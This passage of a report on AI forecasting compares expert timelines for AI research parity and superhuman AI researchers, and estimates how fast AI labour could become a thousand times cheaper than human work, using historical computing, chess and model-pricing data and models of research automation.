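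Subtracting one of his medians from another doesn't give the time he expects between the two milestones. His median for AI that beats top experts at remote work is about 3.5 years after his median for research parity, but if research parity comes before 2035, he expects the next step to take only about 1.75 years. The gap between the medians is longer because each milestone has some chance of taking a very long time, and the later date includes the possible delays to both.

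The earliest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. It previously focused on the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

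In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of that below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

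They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI", which could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028.

Several of their methods point to similar dates. Extending the recent trend in research judgement gives July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027. Extending reports of how much AI helps staff gives mid-2028. But these methods rely heavily on recent data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up between 1.3-fold and threefold. If AI caused 80% of it, AI's contribution could be between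 about 1.2-fold and 2.5-fold.

The exact milestone can have little effect on the forecast date when progress is this fast. In April, Kokotajlo thought an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of one year, while Eli Lifland thought it would need 125 years. In a reply to readers of the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland calculated that raising the requirement from one year to 125 delayed the forecast date only from October 2028 to December 2029. At a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, that increase would take 31 months, but their model allows doublings to speed up.

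| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Physical work? | Cost limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | HLMI | 50% by 2047 | Yes | Below human cost |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 50% by 2116 | Yes | Below human cost |
| Expert panel, May 2026 | AGI | Median 2050, if before 2100 | No | Five times human cost |
| Cotra, April 2026 | AI research parity | Median early 2030 | No | No |
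| Cotra, April 2026 | AI production parity | Median mid-2032 | Yes | No |
| Greenblatt, early 2026 | AI research parity | Median early 2031 | No | No |
| Greenblatt, early 2026 | AI production and conflict parity | Median late 2034 | Yes | No |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No | No |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No | No |

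The forecasts from before November may already be out of date. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, is more cautious. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He argues they should have updated their views months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their progress.

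Leaving out cost may not matter much for software. Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence in January that AI usually does a task cheaply or not at all, which is also Cunningham's view. Cost matters much more for robots. AI production could reach parity in Cotra's sense even if the robots cost several times as much as the people they replace, and Anthropic expects robots to take decades to become competitive on cost. Parity on all tasks at equal cost could therefore come well after the dates in the table for AI production.

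### Multiplying the requirements

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders made a detailed sceptical case in their 2023 essay, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They considered AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, which is close to parity on all tasks. They listed ten requirements for such AI, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones had been met, and multiplied the probabilities.

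| Requirement by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for AGI | 60% |
| A way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| AI labour below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| A huge increase in chips and power | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No derailment by delays that AI itself causes | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
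| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% |

The ten probabilities multiply to 0.4%. The five technical requirements lower the result most, with probabilities that multiply to 1.1%, compared with 38% for the five about derailment.

Multiplying the estimates is valid if each one assumes that the earlier requirements have been met, but people find it hard to make that assumption. Suppose that five requirements each have a 50% chance of being met. If they are independent, the chance of meeting all five is 3%. Suppose instead that AI progress will be either fast, giving each requirement a 90% chance, or slow, giving each a 10% chance, and that both are equally likely. Each requirement still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of meeting all five is 30%. The chances of meeting technical requirements probably do rise and fall together like this. If cheap AI could already learn faster than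 people, it would help a lot with designing robots and chip factories.

Later evidence is most relevant to cost, which had the lowest probability. On software tasks near the limit of their ability, the best models cost about 3% as much as people, or $4.50 for work that would take a person an hour at METR's rate of $150 an hour. So AI labour can be cheap for work it can already do, but the price of AI that could do everything is still unknown.

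The evidence on learning is mixed. In June 2026 Anthropic's Fable finished the video game Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours. Cotra thinks this is not very far from a ten-year-old's time, and she considers Fable more efficient than the child's much larger brain. Robots still need far more data to learn, and their speed and reliability now look like bigger obstacles than their price. Greenblatt sees signs that memory supply is already holding back growth in computing, and he expects that growth to start slowing within about three years.

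Raising only the cost requirement to 90% lifts the combined probability from 0.4% to 2.2%. Also raising the other two software requirements, algorithms and learning, to 90% lifts it to 8%, and then setting robots and chips at 80% each lifts it to 18%. Even if all the technical requirements were certain to be met, it would be only 38%, because of the possible derailments. But the derailment estimates make most sense if the work takes until 2043. If machines were on track to meet the technical requirements by 2033, a war or depression could delay them by five years and they would still arrive before 2043. Regulation might cause a longer delay than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed, since Lifland and colleagues are among those now calling for an industry-wide pause.

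Their estimate of 0.4% now looks much too low. The list still helps interpret the forecasts for 2027 and 2028, which depend mainly on the software requirements and leave out cheap robots.

### How good have past forecasts been?

It is too early to score the long-range forecasts, but many short-range forecasts for software have predicted slower progress than occurred. In 2023, AI researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, and it took three. In 2025, experts in Murphy and colleagues' study gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040. That is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year, and it happened within about a year.

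Forecasters have also overestimated progress. Cotra's predictions for 2025 were too high on every benchmark she considered except FrontierMath. But she predicted that leading AI companies' revenue would reach about $17 billion a year, far below the actual $30.5 billion, although her starting figure may have been too low.

For 2026, Cotra chose five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and five harder ones with about a 20% chance, so she expected about five successes. By August 13, AI had finished two Pokémon games and solved the hardest problem at the 2026 IMO, and she thought it could probably make a simple visual novel. She was unsure whether it could organise a child's birthday party. She counted one of the harder tasks, a publishable mathematics paper, as achieved in spirit, because AI had the results but perhaps couldn't write them up. AI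 was nowhere near organising a wedding, another of the harder tasks. With more than four months left, AI had about four successes, and Cotra judged that it was reaching milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted.

If the same were true of the 24 years that researchers in 2023 expected HLMI to take, the date would move from 2047 to about 2040. But Cotra warns against mechanically applying her results to more extreme milestones. She chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Her 80th percentile for METR's time horizon at the end of 2026 was about 40 hours, so the working week that METR reported in November is near the top of the range she considered likely.

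*AI 2027* described AI taking over coding and then reaching superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. In November, however, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's effect on the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Both findings can be true because the November calculation covers only one measure, while the pace estimate covers a range of them.

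Anthropic has made one of the boldest forecasts, predicting that "powerful AI" will arrive by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all, tried to make it precise enough to test, and judged it unlikely to come true.

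## How long does it take machines to become a thousand times cheaper?

The price of reaching a fixed score on an AI test has recently fallen five- to tenfold a year. If the cost of whole jobs fell that fast, machines would go from matching human teams at equal cost to being a thousand times cheaper in three to four and a half years. With better chips alone, it would take nearly 20 years.

### The arithmetic

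Suppose that a human team always charges H for a job. At parity the machine team charges H too. If its cost then falls by a factor of g every year, it charges H / g^t after t years, and the cost ratio is g^t. Setting the ratio equal to 1,000 gives:

t = log 1,000 / log g

| Annual cost factor (g) | Yearly fall in cost | Years from parity to a thousandfold advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 29% | 20.5 |
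| 2 | 50% | 10 |
| 3 | 67% | 6.3 |
| 10 | 90% | 3 |
| 40 | 97.5% | 1.9 |

If machine costs fall by a factor of 2 each year instead of 1.4, machines become a thousand times cheaper more than ten years sooner. A factor of 40 instead of 10 shortens the wait by just over one year. Rising wages make little difference. If human costs rose 3% a year while machine costs fell threefold a year, the wait for a thousandfold change in relative cost would be 6.1 years instead of 6.3.

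If the cost ratio is already R, it takes another log(1,000 / R) / log g years to reach 1,000. For Putnam problems with proofs in Lean, the ratio was about 3.6 in October 2026, and the average machine cost had fallen from $68 to $21 in nine months, equivalent to a 4.8-fold drop per year (g = 4.8). At that rate the ratio would reach 1,000 in mid-2030, when a proof would cost about eight cents.

The formula assumes that g stays constant and that every part of the cost falls together. History gives little support for the first assumption.

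### Calculation by hand and by machine

Arithmetic is the best-documented case of machines becoming far cheaper than people. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compared 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to personal computers, with a person working by hand. Nordhaus set the speed of hand calculation at one unit per second, which corresponds to someone who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. At that speed, a person needs 278 hours to complete a million units. Nordhaus expressed the cost of the same work by machine in hours of a worker's pay, so dividing 278 by his figure gives the cost ratio. The table uses the median device of each period.

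| Period | Machine cost, in hours of pay | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Late 19th century | 53 | 5 |
| 1900–1939 | 31 | 9 |
| 1940–1949 | 3.2 | 88 |
| 1950–1959 | 0.07 | 3,900 |
| 1960–1969 | 0.003 | 100,000 |
| 1970–1979 | 0.00004 | 7 million |
| 2000–2006 | 0.000000000008 | 34 trillion |

Machines reached parity some time before the end of the 19th century. Interpolating between the medians puts the thousandfold mark in the early 1950s, so getting there from parity took at least 60 years and perhaps closer to a century. Most of the gain came in roughly the last ten years of that period.

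Between the late 19th century and 1900–1939, the cost of machine calculation fell about 1.3% a year relative to wages. At that rate, a thousandfold fall would have taken more than 500 years. Nordhaus dates the break in the trend to about 1944, when engineers were moving from mechanical calculators to electronic computers. Over the next six decades, costs fell about 1.6-fold a year relative to wages, or a thousandfold every 15 years. They fell fastest from the 1980s to the 1990s, at about 2.1-fold a year, or a thousandfold in a little over nine years.

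Early calculators needed a clerk to key in every number, so they weren't machine teams. In 1909 the Burroughs company reported that a clerk paid $8 a week needed nine minutes to list and add a column of figures by hand, and a minute and a half with its machine. Even a free machine would have made the work only six times cheaper, because the clerk still had to be paid. Electronic computers could carry out a long calculation without a person at each step, which probably explains part of the sudden acceleration.

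The choice of human baseline mattered here too. At a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a Japanese abacus champion took an average of 75 seconds to add 50 numbers, while the US Army's best electric-calculator operator in Japan took 120 seconds. Nordhaus estimates that the champion worked about four and a half times as fast as someone with a pencil. But judging by Japanese licensing exams, abacus users at the lowest grade were only about 10% faster than someone with a pencil.

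Nordhaus warns that his data from before 1945 are crude, and some estimates of the same machine's performance differ threefold. His measure also covers only calculation. Between 1969 and 2004, on the logarithmic scale he uses, the official US price index for computers fell about 23% a year relative to other prices, while the cost of computing power fell more than 50%. At those rates, a thousandfold fall would take about 30 years by the price index and less than 14 by the cost of computing power. One reason for the difference is that a computer contains much more than a processor. In late 2005 the processor accounted for $218 of the price of one $809 Dell computer.

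Even the slower figure is unusually fast. The price of electricity fell about 6% a year relative to wages in its first half-century of use. At that rate, a thousandfold fall takes 115 years.

### Horses and engines

Machines can take over a job without a thousandfold cost advantage. As engines replaced them, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from roughly 25 million around 1920 to about 3 million by 1960, although engines were never close to a thousand times cheaper.

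At modern prices, a horse's work costs roughly 3.5 times as much as the petrol a tractor would burn to do the same work. This assumes that petrol costs $4 a gallon and that a horse costs $10 a day to feed and look after. A gallon of petrol contains about 34 kilowatt-hours of energy, so an engine that turns a quarter of that into motion delivers about 11 horsepower-hours. A horse that works at one horsepower for eight hours delivers eight. Horses also eat on their days off, so if the horse worked only one day in three, its work would cost about 11 times as much as the petrol. Including the price of the tractor would lower both ratios.

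Adding machines also spread while their cost advantage was small. Nordhaus estimates that manufacturers made 6,700 calculating devices in the 1890s and 780,000 in the 1910s, when the typical machine was less than ten times cheaper than hand calculation.

A much larger advantage changes how much work people want done. Few customers would have paid clerks to simulate the weather or draw video games by hand. Nordhaus estimates that the computing power available per hour of work in the United States grew about a trillionfold from the mid-20th century to 2005. If machines sold market studies at a thousandth of the human price, a company might likewise order one for every decision instead of one a year.

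### Crossing the human range of skill

Machines become a thousand times cheaper when the cost of a fixed level of skill falls by that factor. The time this takes is easy to confuse with the time machines need to go from beginner to champion, which is a change in skill regardless of cost.

Chess has good records of skill because players earn Elo ratings by beating other rated players. A beginner is rated about 800, and the highest rating any person has reached is 2,882. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a program played at about 800 in 1957, and the program Rybka reached 2,902 in 2006. Computers therefore took about 49 years to cross the human range, though the 1957 rating comes from a diagram with no stated source. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but one match didn't prove it was the stronger player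 overall.

*The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* (Grace, 2015) found a similar pattern in other games. Backgammon programs took about two decades to cross the human range. The clearest exceptions, where machines took years instead of decades, were easy or narrow tasks such as arithmetic. Grace thought this was some reason to expect general AI to cross the range slowly too, but noted that games might be a poor guide if their progress came mostly from hardware while progress in general AI came from better algorithms or more data. Recent progress in mathematics has been much faster than in chess. AI systems went from a silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024 to full marks in 2026.

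Once chess programs had matched the best human, the cost of playing at that level fell quickly. By 2020 the best program had a rating of 3,558, or 676 points above the human record. Grace gives a rule of thumb that doubling a program's hardware adds 30 to 60 points. If that rule held across the whole gap, the 2020 program could have matched the best human after its hardware was halved 11 to 23 times, leaving less than a two-thousandth of its computing power. Champion-level chess would then have become a thousand times cheaper within 14 years, less than a third of the time programs took to reach that level. The estimate is rough, because people and programs are rated separately and the rule may not hold over so many doublings.

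### The price of a fixed score

Researchers measure how fast AI is getting cheaper by choosing a test score and tracking the lowest price at which any model reaches it. Epoch AI did this for six tests and found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. A thousandfold fall would take about three years at the slowest of those rates and about one year at the fastest. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, and at that rate a thousandfold fall would take just under two years.

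In Epoch's longest price series, the price fell about 860-fold in less than three years. In November 2021, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 44% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, at $60 per million tokens. In October 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a small Google model, scored 75% at seven cents per million. But Epoch warns that the fastest falls in its data happened in the most recent year and may not continue.

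A lower price per token doesn't always make an answer cheaper, because models that reason at length use many more tokens. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) therefore calculated what each model cost to run through a whole test. Using prices from April 2024 to November 2025, they estimated how fast that cost fell after adjusting for the score. The table gives their results for models that offered a better score or a lower price than earlier ones, and shows how long a thousandfold fall would take at each rate.

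| Test | Annual cost factor (90% interval) | Years to a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| PhD-level science questions | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 4.1 (2.8–7.7) |
| Competition mathematics | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 2.8 (2.1–4.2) |
| Fixing software bugs | 4.7 (0.7–32) | 4.5 (2.0–never) |

The software result is based on only 13 price points, and its interval includes the possibility that costs rose. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower rates partly to counting all tokens and partly to leaving out the early years, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

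The results also varied with the score. On the science questions, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. At those rates, a thousandfold fall would take two years for the highest band and 13 for the lowest. One possible explanation is that prices fall quickly just after machines first reach a level of performance, then more slowly. If a price fell 31-fold in the first year after parity and 1.7-fold a year after that, a thousandfold fall would take seven and a half years, rather than the two years estimated from the first year alone.

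The ARC-AGI puzzles show how much the required score matters. In a table from ARC Prize, an early version of o3 scored 75.7% at $200 a task, while a later version scored 60.8% at 50 cents. The cost fell 400-fold, but the score also fell by 15 points, so this doesn't measure the fall in cost at a fixed score. Prices also vary widely between models available at the same time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored about 33%, but Flash cost less than four cents a task and Pro cost 57 cents. A buyer using Pro could have cut the cost 15-fold by switching to Flash.

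List prices for broad classes of model fall more slowly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that the price of a token halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest class and every 1.55 years for the middle one. At those rates, a thousandfold fall would take about 11 and 15 years respectively. These figures understate progress because a cheap model in 2026 can do far more than a cheap model could in 2023.

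### Hardware, software and profit margins

AI gets cheaper when chips improve, when software needs less computing to do the same work, and when sellers accept lower profits. Gundlach and colleagues separated these three causes by looking at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Companies that host the same open model compete, so they can't charge much more than the model costs to run.

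On the science questions, the cost of using open-weight models fell 4.6-fold a year. Hardware costs fell about 30% a year, a factor of 1.43, which leaves 3.2 for better software. For all models together, including those that only their developers can sell, the cost fell 5.3-fold. The extra factor of about 1.15 probably came from shrinking profit margins:

5.3 = 3.2 × 1.43 × 1.15

The same calculation for competition mathematics gives almost the same figure for software but 2.5 for margins, so much of the difference between the two tests may come from how companies set prices. At 4.6-fold a year, hardware and software improvements together would make machines a thousand times cheaper in four and a half years, while software improvements alone would take about six.

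Hardware alone would take much longer. Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar grew by 49% a year between early 2023 and the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 36–66%. At that pace, a thousandfold gain takes 17 years, or 14 to 22 years across the interval. The first and last figures in the series imply a slower rate of about 40%. Coyle and Hampton (2023) found in *Twenty-first century progress in computing* that the costs of computing in general were still falling rapidly, but that the decline had slowed since the mid-2010s.

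Lower margins can't keep reducing prices for long. A company that charges four times its costs can cut its price fourfold, but after that it needs better hardware or software to go further without losing money.

One of OpenAI's recent price cuts seems to be much larger than its engineering gains can explain. On July 30, 2026, it cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest current model, by 80%. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the cut to greater efficiency. A post on the company's forum, *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*, lists 20% lower serving costs from one set of improvements and at least 15% more efficient token generation from another. If those gains are separate, together they lower costs by about 30%, a factor of 1.4. An 80% cut is a factor of five, so the remaining factor of about 3.5 would have to come from lower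 margins and any savings the post didn't mention.

Competition is a likely reason for OpenAI's price cut. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) points to pressure from cheap Chinese open-weight models, and OpenAI did not cut the price of its most powerful version that day. Woolf's *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026) notes that Luna would have been worse value than DeepSeek V4 Pro without the cut.

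The 80 percent price cut has a large effect on any estimate of g. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut*, OpenAI says Luna matches the leading models of a year earlier at about six cents for every dollar they cost. That is a 17-fold fall in a year, and at that rate a thousandfold advantage would take two and a half years. At Luna's old price, 30 cents on the dollar, the fall would have been 3.3-fold and the same advantage would have taken nearly six years.

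### Are prices still falling?

Prices for leading models kept dropping through September 2026. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. On September 29 it released GPT-6.1 Sol at $2 and $10, and Woolf found its performance comparable to Astra's. If he is right, the price of that level of performance fell by a factor of five in 26 days.

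A model's headline price can leave out the largest part of an agent's bill. An agent rereads its whole conversation at every step, and developers charge a lower "cache" price for text the model has already processed. According to Woolf, these rereads account for 96–99% of coding agents' token costs. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had the same input and output prices as Fable 5 but a 75% lower cache price, which he estimates made it 70–75% cheaper to use.

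Average prices were still falling in November, when the average weighted by use was 39% lower than in October, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). That figure overstates the price cuts, because the average also falls when customers switch to cheaper models, and use of two cheap Chinese models rose that month. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, 83% of paid models kept the same price all month. The rest had 129 price cuts and 123 increases, according to overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026), and about half of these changes returned a model to a price from the previous 30 days.

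There are some signs of a reversal. oaoage's *AI ツールの料金・利用上限の変更履歴（2025年から）* (2026), a price log last updated on November 29, lists Google's plans to double the prices of Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon on December 1, and of two smaller models on January 1. If AI otherwise gets five times cheaper every year, doubling a price cancels about five months of that decline. But planned rises don't always happen, and Anthropic dropped a 50% increase it had scheduled for Claude Sonnet 5 in September.

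The rent on a given chip can rise even while new chips offer more performance for the purchase price. EconoTimes reports that in November rents rose 4.4% for Nvidia's A100, 6.7% for the newer H100 and 10.9% for the B200, the newest of the three. If rent rose 10.9% every month, it would be about 3.5 times as high after a year, enough to cancel the gains that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to software, but one month is too short to establish such a trend. The price of a common type of working memory rose 1.7%, its second monthly rise in a row, while the price of a type of storage chip fell 15%.

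AI companies can keep cutting prices while rents rise only if their software improves fast enough or they accept lower profits. The late-2026 figures therefore give more reason to doubt hardware's contribution than software's.

### Why a falling price can mislead

Researchers can measure the price of a fixed score only after some model has reached it. The rates therefore come from tests that machines have already passed, and may not apply to work they still fail at. The best AI agent with a published score failed 84% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Those projects have no price to track yet, because AI agents have not produced acceptable results for them at any price.

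The measured fall in prices also depends on which models are counted. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model in their data, not just those that improved on earlier scores or prices, the yearly fall in price slowed from 5.3-fold to 3.8-fold for science and from 11.7-fold to 7-fold for mathematics. They suggest that developers were aiming for other qualities, such as speed or skills the tests didn't measure. A client who needs those qualities may not be able to switch to the model that reaches a given test score most cheaply, and would see costs fall more slowly.

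Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model through a test rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, even as the price of any given score fell. In their example, computing becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much of it, so the best score costs ten times as much as before. Ord and his critic disagree about whether agents' costs follow this pattern relative to human wages.

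Costs can fall for one client and rise for another, even if both start with the same model. Suppose the price of a fixed level of performance falls tenfold a year, while the cost of using the best model triples each year. After three years, a client who still needs only the original standard pays a thousandth of the original price, while one who always buys the best model pays 27 times as much as at the start.

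The falling price is the better guide for jobs with a fixed standard, such as producing a proof that a computer can check, but a poor one when the standard keeps rising, as it does for a military staff whose opponent also buys the newest model. Both sides may then have to pay more each year just to keep an even chance of winning.

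## Would machines that do research widen the gap faster?

AI systems now do part of the research that makes AI cheaper, so the assumption that costs fall by the same factor each year may not hold. If each improvement helps them find the next one sooner, costs will fall faster every year and a thousandfold advantage will arrive earlier. Evidence from 2026 suggests that this has begun at Anthropic, but it is much less clear how far it can go before a shortage of computing power for experiments slows it down.

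### How research feeds back into cost

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into coming up with ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Suppose a company's AI agents do all of this. When they find a more efficient way to train or run a model, the same chips do more AI work, so a given job costs less. The company's research budget then buys more agent time, which speeds up the search for the next improvement. But the agents will usually find the easy improvements first, and later ones will take more work.

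A simple model shows which effect wins. Let A be software efficiency, the amount of AI work each chip can do, and R the total research effort so far:

A = R^r

Each doubling of total research effort, R, then doubles efficiency, A, r times. If people do none of the research and the number of chips is fixed, the company's yearly research effort is proportional to A. When r is 1, each doubling of R takes twice as much effort as the one before, but the agents also do twice as much per year, so efficiency keeps doubling at regular intervals. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1, so that doubling R more than doubles A. In general, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^((1 − r)/r) times as long as the last.

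Suppose machines have just reached parity and software efficiency is doubling every six months. If that pace held constant (g = 4), machines would become a thousand times cheaper in five years. The table shows how the feedback changes this.

| r | Time for the first doubling | Time for the tenth doubling | Years to a thousandfold advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6 months | 29 months | 12.3 |
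| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 2 months | 3.1 |
| 2 | 6 months | 8 days | 1.7 |

The first row means that the feedback can't sustain the pace by itself. It doesn't mean that handing research to machines would slow it down, because the model leaves out the new chips that AI companies keep buying.

### How fast do the main models run?

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimates how long AI would take to go from doing 20% of cognitive tasks to doing all of them. An important input is how much more computing it would take to train the more capable system, and Davidson's best guess was about 10,000 times as much, after allowing for better software. The model combines this with growth in spending, chips and software, and lets AI speed up the research as it takes over more tasks. Davidson gave even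 odds that the step from 20% to all tasks would take less than three years. The forecast is about ability, so it covers the approach to parity more than the period after it.

Davidson and Tom Houlden studied the later period for Forethought, a research organisation, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They assumed that AI had fully automated AI research and that the number of chips stayed fixed. Their values for r ranged from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2, which allows for either a loop that fades or one that accelerates sharply. They gave a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would happen in one year, and a 20% chance that more than ten would. If a normal year of progress cuts costs fourfold, a thousandfold fall takes about five normal years. Their estimates would then imply a chance of between 20% and 60% that costs fall a thousandfold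 within one year.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), from the group behind *AI 2027*, estimates the time needed for a step closer to the one from parity to a thousandfold advantage. The step begins with an AI system that can do a leading company's programming at the same cost and speed as its engineers, and ends with a "superhuman coder". At that point, the company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 agents for every human research engineer, each finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

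| Forecaster | Months to become 30 times faster and cheaper | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 6.9 | 1–48 |
| Jurkovic | 6 | 1–36 |
| FutureSearch forecasters | 13.5 | 4.5–36 |

These are months at the 2024 rate of progress, and the forecasters based them on past falls in the price of AI. Two 30-fold falls make a 900-fold fall, so if the pace held, a thousandfold advantage would take about twice as long as a 30-fold one, or about 14 months by Lifland's median and about 27 by FutureSearch's.

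Lifland's median implies that costs fall about 370-fold a year. That is within Epoch's range for the price of a fixed test score, but far above the five- to tenfold yearly falls in the cost of running whole tests. At five- to tenfold a year, becoming 30 times cheaper would take 18 to 25 months. That is still inside all three intervals, though the forecasters also required a 30-fold gain in speed. Their estimates show how fast recent price trends could close the gap before counting any speedup of research by AI. Their full model includes that speedup, which shortens the step.

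### The limits on experiments

The simple model leaves out what the agents need to test their ideas. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that a faster team can write and debug its programs in hours instead of days but must still wait for computing time, power and clean data.

Economists often represent this with a formula in which two inputs can partly replace each other. If labour and computing matter equally:

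research effort = √(labour × computing for experiments)

Quadrupling the labour then only doubles the research. If the number of chips is fixed, progress accelerates only when r exceeds 2, instead of 1. With r at 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 26% longer than the last, and the thousandfold advantage in the earlier example takes about 17 years instead of 3.1. If the company doubles its computing for experiments every year, that growth sets the pace, rather than the number of agents. Software efficiency then settles at one doubling every eight months, so ten doublings take just under seven years.

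Better software can also reduce the computing that experiments need. If a new method halves the computing needed to train a small test model, the company can run twice as many of these tests on the same chips. If this happened to all experiments, both inputs would grow with efficiency and the condition would go back to r above 1. But some ideas work only in large models, so the company has to test them at close to full scale, and these tests grow as its best models grow.

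Cotra uses the same formula to estimate how much AI must be speeding up researchers if a company's overall progress has doubled. Progress comes from better methods and from larger training runs. If only the methods are improving faster, they must improve two to three times as fast as before. Because labour is only half of what produces better methods, researchers must work four to nine times as fast. Faster researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra puts the required speed-up at perhaps tenfold after several months of faster progress.

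Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses instead that researchers working about five times as fast would double overall progress, and puts the figure implied by the AI Futures Project's model at about eight. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the gain it was seeing, or about 40-fold on Redwood's reading. Redwood thinks a 40-fold speed-up would do much more than double progress. The disagreement is over how tightly computing power limits research, and it greatly affects forecasts. According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff now informally report a 12-fold gain, enough to double progress on every estimate except the company's own.

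A stricter version of the objection is that the slowest step sets the pace, however fast the others become. If machines speed up all but a tenth of the work, research can go at most ten times as fast. Kwa, a researcher at METR, applies this reasoning to programming. If researchers spend half their time on code, and each piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, their output could at most double even if the coding took no time. Yet Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Either the other work isn't such a strict limit, or much of the extra code isn't worth much. Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

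Anthropic expects the slow steps to be reviewing what the machines write, choosing which experiments to run, and getting enough chips and energy. It also argues that good judgement may matter less than people think, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. There is some evidence that models' judgement is improving. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had chosen a wrong direction and had its models suggest what to do next. A model acting as judge rated the best model's suggestion above the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. Because the test included only cases where the researchers had chosen badly, it can't show that models choose better than people in general.

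### Nine agents against two researchers

Anthropic has also run something close to an equal-budget contest in AI research. The problem was how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one, a stand-in for people supervising machines smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from the correct answers.

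Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, then gave the problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed ideas, ran experiments, and shared results and code on a forum. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, the agents reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing and model fees. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day at the $150 an hour used earlier, their time cost $16,800, so the agents scored about four times as high for roughly the same money. This doesn't give a cost ratio for equal performance, because the researchers stopped at 0.23 and nobody knows what reaching 0.97 would have cost them.

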